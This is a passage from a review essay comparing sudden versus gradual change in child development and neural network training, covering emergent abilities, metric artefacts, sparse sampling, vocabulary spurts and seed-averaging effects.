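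Dynamic systems theory can more reasonably be credited with predicting this kind of result than most others in this area, because heightened sensitivity near a transition is one of the catastrophe flags. Lee and colleagues instead used singular learning theory and treated influence as a *susceptibility*, physicists' term for a system's response to a small disturbance. Neither theory predicted the training step at which extra examples would start to help.

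### Choosing data to shape a network's structure

If researchers know how a network's structure responds to its data, they can try to work backwards and choose data that will produce a particular structure. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from the approximation

dμ = χ dh,

where dh is a small change in the data, dμ is the resulting change in measures of the network's structure, and χ contains the susceptibilities that connect them. If 1% more of some kind of text raises a measure by 0.02, raising it by 0.1 should take 5% more. With many measures and many kinds of text, the researchers solve for all the changes together.

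They first tried to control induction heads in transformers with 3 million parameters. They identified the tokens most closely connected with these heads and multiplied their weight in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four networks for each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With a weight of 2 or 4, they formed sooner and responded more strongly to repeated patterns. Networks with a weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

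This is good evidence that the selected tokens cause induction heads to form, but weaker evidence for the theory used to select them. Most of these tokens complete a pair that has already appeared in the text, so a simple rule that found repeated pairs might have worked as well. The researchers did not compare the two methods. The intervention was also not perfectly selective, because a weight of 0 changed how the network responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets.

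The result also complicates the evidence that early experience can be harmful. Wang and Murfet applied the extra weight to tokens from the first step and found faster development, whereas Lee and colleagues found that extra weight early in training caused delays. The two teams selected tokens differently, and Lee's team removed the extra weight after 500 steps and used only one random initialization. The delays might therefore come from the sudden return to normal token weights or from that particular initialization. Applying both schedules to the same tokens, with several random initializations, could separate these explanations.

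Wang and Murfet's second experiment tested whether data can determine which of two rules a network learns. The network had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested, as "(())" is and "))((" is not. The researchers left out of the training data any strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. The researchers used the omitted strings as a test, since only networks that checked the nesting would reject them.

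They trained 100 networks on each of three data sets:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | Most networks counted, some checked nesting |
| With added strings that were nearly nested | 0.004 | All 100 networks counted |
| With added strings that had nearly equal counts | 0.497 | More networks checked nesting |

Both rules gave the same answers on all the added strings, so the additions did not directly teach the network which rule to use. They were meant to influence that choice by changing each solution's local learning coefficient (LLC). As predicted, the nearly nested strings raised the LLC of networks that checked nesting and hardly affected the LLC of those that counted. The strings with nearly equal counts were supposed to raise the LLC of networks that counted, but they lowered it in both groups, more strongly in networks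 that checked nesting. The outcome shifted in the predicted direction, but through a different mechanism from the one the researchers intended. They suggest that their changes to the data were too large for the linear approximation.

The Bayesian explanation also has trouble accounting for the mixture of both rules that the original data produced. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, the free energy formula gives odds of about n^Δλ in favour of the simpler one, where n is the number of examples and Δλ is the difference in LLC. With 10,000 examples and a difference of only 0.5, the odds would be 100 to 1. So either the two coefficients were almost equal, or the starting weights and the path of gradient descent mattered more than the formula allows. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between Bayesian learning and ordinary training is still a hypothesis.

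Wang and Murfet compare their method to the chemical signals that guide cells in an embryo towards different fates, a process that biologists model with bifurcations. The two clusters of networks fit this model, but three data sets are too few to show whether the share of networks that learn each rule changes gradually or suddenly with the data. The comparison also emphasises small changes at the right time, whereas Wang and Murfet changed the data from the beginning and left adjustments during training to future work.

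### Training on simulated retinal waves

Before birth, waves of spontaneous activity spread across an animal's retina and help organise its visual system. In *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) tested how much structure a network could gain from such activity alone. They trained vision transformers, which process images in small patches, on up to 160,000 frames from a simulator of these waves, using settings for chicks. The networks had 23 million to 36 million parameters. The researchers trained each design from three random starting points.

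Training made the network's responses more alike for frames within the same 300 milliseconds and less alike for frames further apart. The researchers then looked for three features of newborn visual systems. After training, the early layers had become sensitive to the orientation of lines, and later layers grouped objects by shape more than by colour. Units in each successive layer also responded to larger areas of the image. Untrained networks had none of these features, and the features became stronger with more training frames.

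As a further control, Pandey and colleagues trained networks on the same frames in scrambled order. The features did not develop, so the individual frames were not enough. This result is less surprising than it first appears, because scrambling also made the task meaningless by forcing the network to treat unrelated frames as similar. The failure shows that this learning method needs smooth sequences.

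The comparison with newborns is also indirect, because the researchers compared the networks with published descriptions of newborn animals and humans, not with recordings of their brain activity. They measured sensitivity to orientation against an idealised pattern in which similarity halves with every 10 degrees of difference. If the simulated waves contained no colour, training on them would have done little to make a network keep colour information, which might explain its preference for shape.

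Pandey and colleagues conclude that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system, but the experiment does not show this. It shows that a general-purpose network can develop some of this organisation from structured input, not that brains develop it in the same way. The designers also supplied the network's layers and learning rule, and an animal needs a working retina before it can produce the waves.

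The result is consistent with Thelen and Smith's view that order can form without a plan, and the researchers cite them among the theorists who emphasise experience. But that view does not predict that early layers will become sensitive to edges or later ones to shapes, and the researchers did not identify an attractor or a critical value. They also did not test whether early experience has a lasting effect. To do that, they would need to train some networks on retinal waves before natural images and others in the reverse order, with the same total amount of each.

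## How scoring, sampling and averaging create or hide jumps

A child or a network can seem to change suddenly because of how researchers score the answers, how often they test, or how they combine the results. The same choices can also make a real jump look gradual. Psychologists and machine learning researchers discovered largely the same errors, mostly separately.

### All-or-nothing scores

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to be absent from small language models and present in large ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps across model sizes often come from the choice of metric. Suppose a problem takes k steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent. If only a completely correct answer counts, the success rate is

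p^k.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts success on a ten-step problem from 35% to 90%. On a 100-step problem, most of the improvement comes later, as accuracy rises from 0.99 to 0.999, although the model gains no new kind of ability.

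A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of an underlying score that grows with the logarithm of model size. If a model passes only when its score exceeds a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at the size where the score crosses that threshold. McClelland's balance scale network changed its answers in the same way when a steadily rising output crossed 2/3.

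Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the metric. According to Quanta Magazine, when they gave credit for partly correct sums, larger models got more and more of the digits right, and the jump disappeared.

Partial credit can also hide a jump. Suppose a model can already do nine of the ten steps and suddenly learns the last one. Its average accuracy per step rises only from 90% to 100%, while its success on whole problems rises from 0 to 100%. Here the all-or-nothing score shows the sudden change more clearly. The formula p^k assumes that all steps are equally hard, so researchers have to check the individual steps to tell whether a jump comes from the scoring or from the model suddenly learning a step.

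### Abilities that stay abrupt under smooth scores

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that several tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, still show discontinuities under continuous metrics. It also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues decided which results counted as emergent. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5 (the total gain of 85 points divided by 10, the median step between models), which is below the cutoff. With so few models, results that include one large jump can easily score below the cutoff.

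Checkpoints from training runs provide evidence closer to the question of development. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), researchers rescored checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. They replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, which for one question is

Σ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)²,

where ŷⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and a perfect model scores 0. On all three measures, performance began to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a certain value.

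Both new scores change smoothly with the model's probabilities, so a pass mark cannot explain this bend. But the bend may not be when the model gained the knowledge. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the jump on MMLU to learning the multiple-choice format. A model could accumulate knowledge steadily but be unable to use it on the exam until it learned to answer with a letter. The format would then be a rate-limiting component.

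*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a new definition of emergence, also proposed by the researchers who rescored the checkpoints. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if models with a higher training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. A model can reach a lower loss by being larger or by training longer, so the definition puts model size and training time on a single scale. But it does not require a jump, because an ability that grows slowly also qualifies once someone chooses a cutoff for having it.

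The arithmetic of scoring applies to training time just as it does to model size. If accuracy on each step of a problem rises smoothly during training, success on problems with many steps will rise steeply. In grokking, hidden progress inside the network can also precede a jump in test accuracy. Evidence about particular abilities is harder to apply to training when it comes from finished models of different sizes.

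Hong and Hong presented their small Shakespeare model as an answer to Schaeffer and colleagues because several continuous measures changed at about the same time. But a smooth rise in the share of correct words could change several of these measures together. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and in the loss on single examples within one run. The review describes it as an open question which of these changes reflect a change in the model's mechanisms.

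### Observing too seldom

*What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (Adolph, Robinson and colleagues, 2008) measured the effect of observing infants less often. Every day, parents of 11 infants noted which of 32 motor skills they had seen, such as sitting, crawling and standing. This produced 261 usable records, each for one skill in one infant. The researchers then deleted days to imitate observations at intervals of 2 to 31 days, and filled each gap with the last observation before it.

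| Observations | Records that look like a single step | Average number of switches between absent and present |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 16% | 11.7 |
| Weekly | 59% | 2.5 |
| Monthly | 93% | 1.2 |

One infant began standing without support one day and did so every day after. Another switched between standing and not standing 21 times over several weeks. The two looked alike in monthly observations. Monthly estimates of the age at which a skill became stable were also off by 15 days on average, and were usually too late.

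Adolph and colleagues suggest that infants learning a skill perform near the limit of their ability, so they meet the criterion on some days and miss it on others. An infant had to balance for three seconds to count as standing, so one who managed two seconds on Monday, four on Tuesday and two on Wednesday would count as standing only on Tuesday, even though their balance had changed little. The daily records show that the step in the monthly data is false, but they don't show how balance improved.

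Sparse observation hides jumps in continuous measurements. Adolph and colleagues cite a finding by Lampl and colleagues that infants grew by as much as 1.65 centimetres in one day, with days or weeks of no growth in between. When researchers measure height every three months, they get the smooth curves of ordinary growth charts.

The diary study's results weaken some of the evidence for stages in children's reasoning, although they cover only motor skills and most of the parents were academics trained in observing behaviour. In van der Maas and Molenaar's study of conservation, 24 children improved sharply between sessions about three weeks apart. A child who wavered between the two rules during those weeks would have produced the same record. Thelen's weekly observations of reaching were frequent by the standards of the field, but they could also have missed changes that lasted a few days.

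Researchers observe a training run at saved checkpoints, much as they observe a child's development at visits. The Pythia language models have a checkpoint at the start, at each power of 2 from step 1 to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A model trains on about 2 billion tokens between consecutive later checkpoints. If induction heads formed in a Pythia model between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens, as in Olsson and colleagues' models, only the checkpoint at step 2,000 would fall in that range.

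In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these checkpoints to find when models learned tasks such as repeating a sequence from earlier in the prompt. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The jump therefore took at most about 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the run, but the probability may have risen smoothly within those steps.

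To save time, Baherwani and colleagues searched for the first successful checkpoint by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. This works only if a model never loses the ability after gaining it. They report checking this assumption, but no check can detect a loss and recovery that both happened between two checkpoints.

According to Adolph and colleagues, psychologists need to know how fast a skill changes to choose how often to observe it, but they have to observe it to find out how fast it changes. Researchers who train neural networks can avoid this circular problem. After finding a jump, they can restart training from the checkpoint before it, with the same data and optimiser settings, and save the model every ten steps.

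### The vocabulary spurt

Many psychologists have believed that toddlers learn words slowly until they know about 50, then switch to a faster rate. Some attributed this *vocabulary spurt* to a sudden insight that things have names. Researchers usually identified a spurt by a threshold, such as ten new words within two and a half weeks. By that criterion, 13 of 18 children in an earlier study had a spurt. But any child who learns tens of thousands of words must cross such a threshold at some point, even if the rate of learning rises gradually.

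*Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt* (Ganger and Brent, 2004) tested whether children shift from a low rate of word learning to a high one. It plotted each child's learning rate against the number of words the child already knew, and fitted two curves with three parameters each, a logistic curve that includes such a shift and a quadratic curve that does not. A child counted as having a spurt only if the shift fell between 20 and 90 words and the data were at least 100 times as probable under the logistic curve. Only 5 of 38 children met both criteria, or 7 if borderline cases are included. The 38 included 17 children from the earlier study, of whom one clearly had a spurt.

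This is good evidence against a universal spurt at around 50 words, but it does not prove that the other children improved gradually, because the test counted every unclear case as no spurt. For one child in the earlier study, the logistic curve explained 98.8% of the variance and the quadratic 97.5%, but the difference was too small to meet the test's threshold because the ratio also depends on the number of observations.

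*A Fresh Look at Vocabulary Spurts* (Dandurand and Shultz, 2011) reanalysed 20 of the same children and found several spurts in 17 of them. It defined a spurt as a statistically reliable rise in the rate of learning followed by a fall. The children averaged three spurts each even with heavy smoothing, and 6.5 with less. Ganger and Brent had found a spurt in only four or five of these children because they required the faster rate to last. A temporary burst, such as the animal names a child might learn after a trip to the zoo, would not show that the child had begun to learn differently.

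Even a lasting acceleration doesn't need a special mechanism. *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion* (McMurray, 2007) simulated a learner that made steady progress on 10,000 words at once. The words' learning times followed a bell curve centred on 4,000 steps. If the standard deviation were 1,000 steps, for instance, the learner would gain about 230 words in the first 2,000 steps, 1,360 in the next 1,000 and 3,410 in the 1,000 after that. Growth accelerates because there are many more words of medium difficulty than easy ones. In McMurray's simulation, it accelerated even when each learned word made the remaining words harder to learn.

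The result depends on how difficulty varies between words. Dandurand and Shultz cite simulations by Mayor and Plunkett in which vocabulary grew at a constant rate. Every word needed the same amount of exposure, and word frequencies followed *Zipf's law*, under which the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the most common one. The tenth word therefore took ten times as long to learn as the first, and the hundredth a hundred times as long, so the simulated learner acquired words at even intervals.

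McMurray also ran a version based on real word frequencies, which made each word's difficulty proportional to the logarithm of its frequency. Under Zipf's law, if the tenth most frequent word then takes one unit of time longer to learn than the first, the hundredth takes two units longer and the thousandth three. Vocabulary would grow tenfold in each unit, so the logarithm itself produces much of the acceleration. McMurray showed that accelerating vocabulary is not evidence for a naming insight, but whether varied difficulty explains the acceleration in real children depends on how long each word takes them to learn.

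Later evidence supports the role of accumulated experience. *Testing theories of the vocabulary spurt with monolingual and bilingual infants* (2024) followed 45 infants who were learning English, French or both. Infants who heard more of a language had earlier spurts in it. The study found a spurt in 76% of the infants, but it counted any infant with a spurt in at least one of several types of vocabulary, and it fitted logistic curves to vocabulary scores rather than to the rate of learning. McMurray's simulated learner also produces an S-shaped vocabulary curve, so this higher figure is not evidence for a switch between two ways of learning.

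### Smooth loss as a sum of small steps

McMurray's learner acquires each word in a single step, but its vocabulary as a whole grows smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain the smooth loss curves of language models in a similar way. They propose that models learn many separate skills, or *quanta*, starting with the ones the data require most often. Suppose that skill number k has a frequency proportional to

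k^(−α),

and that learning it lowers the loss on the tokens that need it by a fixed amount. After n skills, the loss that remains to be removed comes from all the rarer skills. If α is greater than 1, it is roughly proportional to

n^(−(α − 1)).

With α = 2, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/n. The hundredth skill removes only about 1% of the remaining loss, so the total loss curve looks smooth even if the model learns that skill all at once. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this account to models that train repeatedly on the same text. Repetition adds no new rare skills to the data, so increasing model size helps less.

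The account predicts the pace of training less well. In Michaud and colleagues' model, the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, much like word learning in the Zipf simulation. With α = 2, the hundredth skill takes 10,000 times as long to learn as the first. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that this model usually predicts slower improvement over training steps than actually occurs. It compares the model with a "Domino" model, in which each skill begins to develop when the previous one is complete. The Domino model seems to fit published results better, but at α = 1 both models wrongly predict that larger networks will not improve.

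Gradual improvements also add up to a smooth curve, so a smooth total does not show that its parts are abrupt. Michaud and colleagues used a language model's gradients to sort its predictions into skills, and tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly followed the required power law. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from training checkpoints that models learn component tasks before tasks that combine them. This order fits the idea of separate skills, but frequency alone could produce it if the components occur more often than the combinations.

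Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for jumps hidden in the total loss. They first grouped examples whose loss changed at similar times. One example may depend on several skills, so they then divided each change in loss among different directions in the network's parameter space. They tested both methods on a network that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping by loss curves alone separated the examples by digit position, and the second method also picked out examples that require carrying a digit.

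The recovery of carrying is the best evidence here, because carrying is a recognisable skill that the simpler method missed. The method is better at finding when a change happened than at showing that it was abrupt. For a curve f, Kangaslahti and colleagues locate the start of a breakthrough where

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest. This expression compares the change just after time t with the change just before it. Even a gently curving line has a point where the expression is largest, so finding that point doesn't distinguish a jump from a slow acceleration.

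### Averages over children and training runs

When individuals improve suddenly but at different times, their average improves gradually. An average can also contain features that no individual has. Dandurand and Shultz found two spurts in the average vocabulary curve of their 20 children that had little in common with any one child's spurts.

Researchers who train networks usually make the opposite mistake, because they often train only one network of each size. Suppose a network scores 90% if it learns a task and 0% if it fails, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises evenly from 9% to 81%, but the most common score changes from 0% to 90% around the middle size. A researcher who trains one network of each size could see a jump almost anywhere.

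Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to add, using 200 random seeds at each network size. The seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. At many sizes, some networks generalised well to the longer sums and others did badly, with few in between. As size increased, the most common score jumped, while the average score and the share of successful networks rose more gradually.

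The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, the loss on the token the network predicted worst. This score avoids both problems with scoring because it has no pass mark and nine easy steps can't hide a hard one. The split appeared abruptly when the networks reached three layers or two attention heads per layer. Networks may therefore need a minimum capacity to learn the task, but the jump a researcher sees in single runs can come at a much larger size.

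Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large language models from scratch many times, so they reset part of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, and trained it further from 80 random starting points. When 5% of the training data came from MMLU, most of the models scored near zero. At 10%, the models split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored about 25% or more. A score near zero means a model did not give answers in the required format, so much of this split reflects whether models learned the format, not what they knew. The models also formed two groups when measured by the continuous loss, while their loss on general text had a single peak.

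In a third experiment, networks learned to turn sentences such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training questions fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%. With six layers, most networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the average would not match any network's score.

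Bimodality is one of the catastrophe flags that smooth growth can also produce. This evidence is still better than most of the evidence from children, because these networks had the same design, mix of data and amount of training, unlike a sample of children of mixed ages. However, Zhao and colleagues mainly compared finished networks, so the two groups do not show how quickly a successful network changed. Some of the failed networks might also have succeeded with more training, as networks that grok do.

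Baherwani and colleagues compared the timing of learning across ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size learned the repetition task at widely different steps, and some small models never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded for each of the two largest sizes. An average over the ten runs would show a gradual rise even if each model's own rise took no more than 1,000 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues had found more regular timing across seeds, possibly because they measured broader abilities.

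Baherwani and colleagues also tested why the change came when it did. They imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model mainly lacked the right attention patterns. But they had chosen the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt, so the recovery would probably be smaller on a new prompt.

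In a simpler task, they trained a transformer to compute 16 output bits, each of which depended on 3 of 16 input bits. The total loss fell in a series of jumps, one each time the network learned which inputs an output depended on. The order and timing varied with the seed. When they biased attention towards the correct inputs, the network learned smoothly and almost at once, so the plateaus were caused by the difficulty of finding those inputs.

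### What a claim of sudden change needs

A claim that something changed suddenly needs a timescale. A skill that appears between two monthly visits may have taken weeks to develop, and one that appears between two Pythia checkpoints may have taken hundreds of steps. Researchers need several observations of the same child or training run during the change to describe its shape.

Researchers also need a score that can register partial improvement, including on the hardest step of the task. They should then test whether a sudden change fits the data better than a smooth curve with about as many adjustable parameters, using enough data to tell the two apart. If they select individuals because their scores jumped, they need separate data to measure how steep the jump was. Repeating the study with other children or random seeds shows whether the change is typical, if they report the individual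 curves along with the average.

Meeting these conditions would show that a change was fast, but not that it was a bifurcation or a phase transition. A good next study of networks would combine the strengths of the two seed studies by training many copies of one model, restarting each from just before its jump, and saving it every few steps while scoring it with a continuous measure. Psychologists cannot restart a child's development, so the closest they can come is to start testing frequently well before they expect the change.
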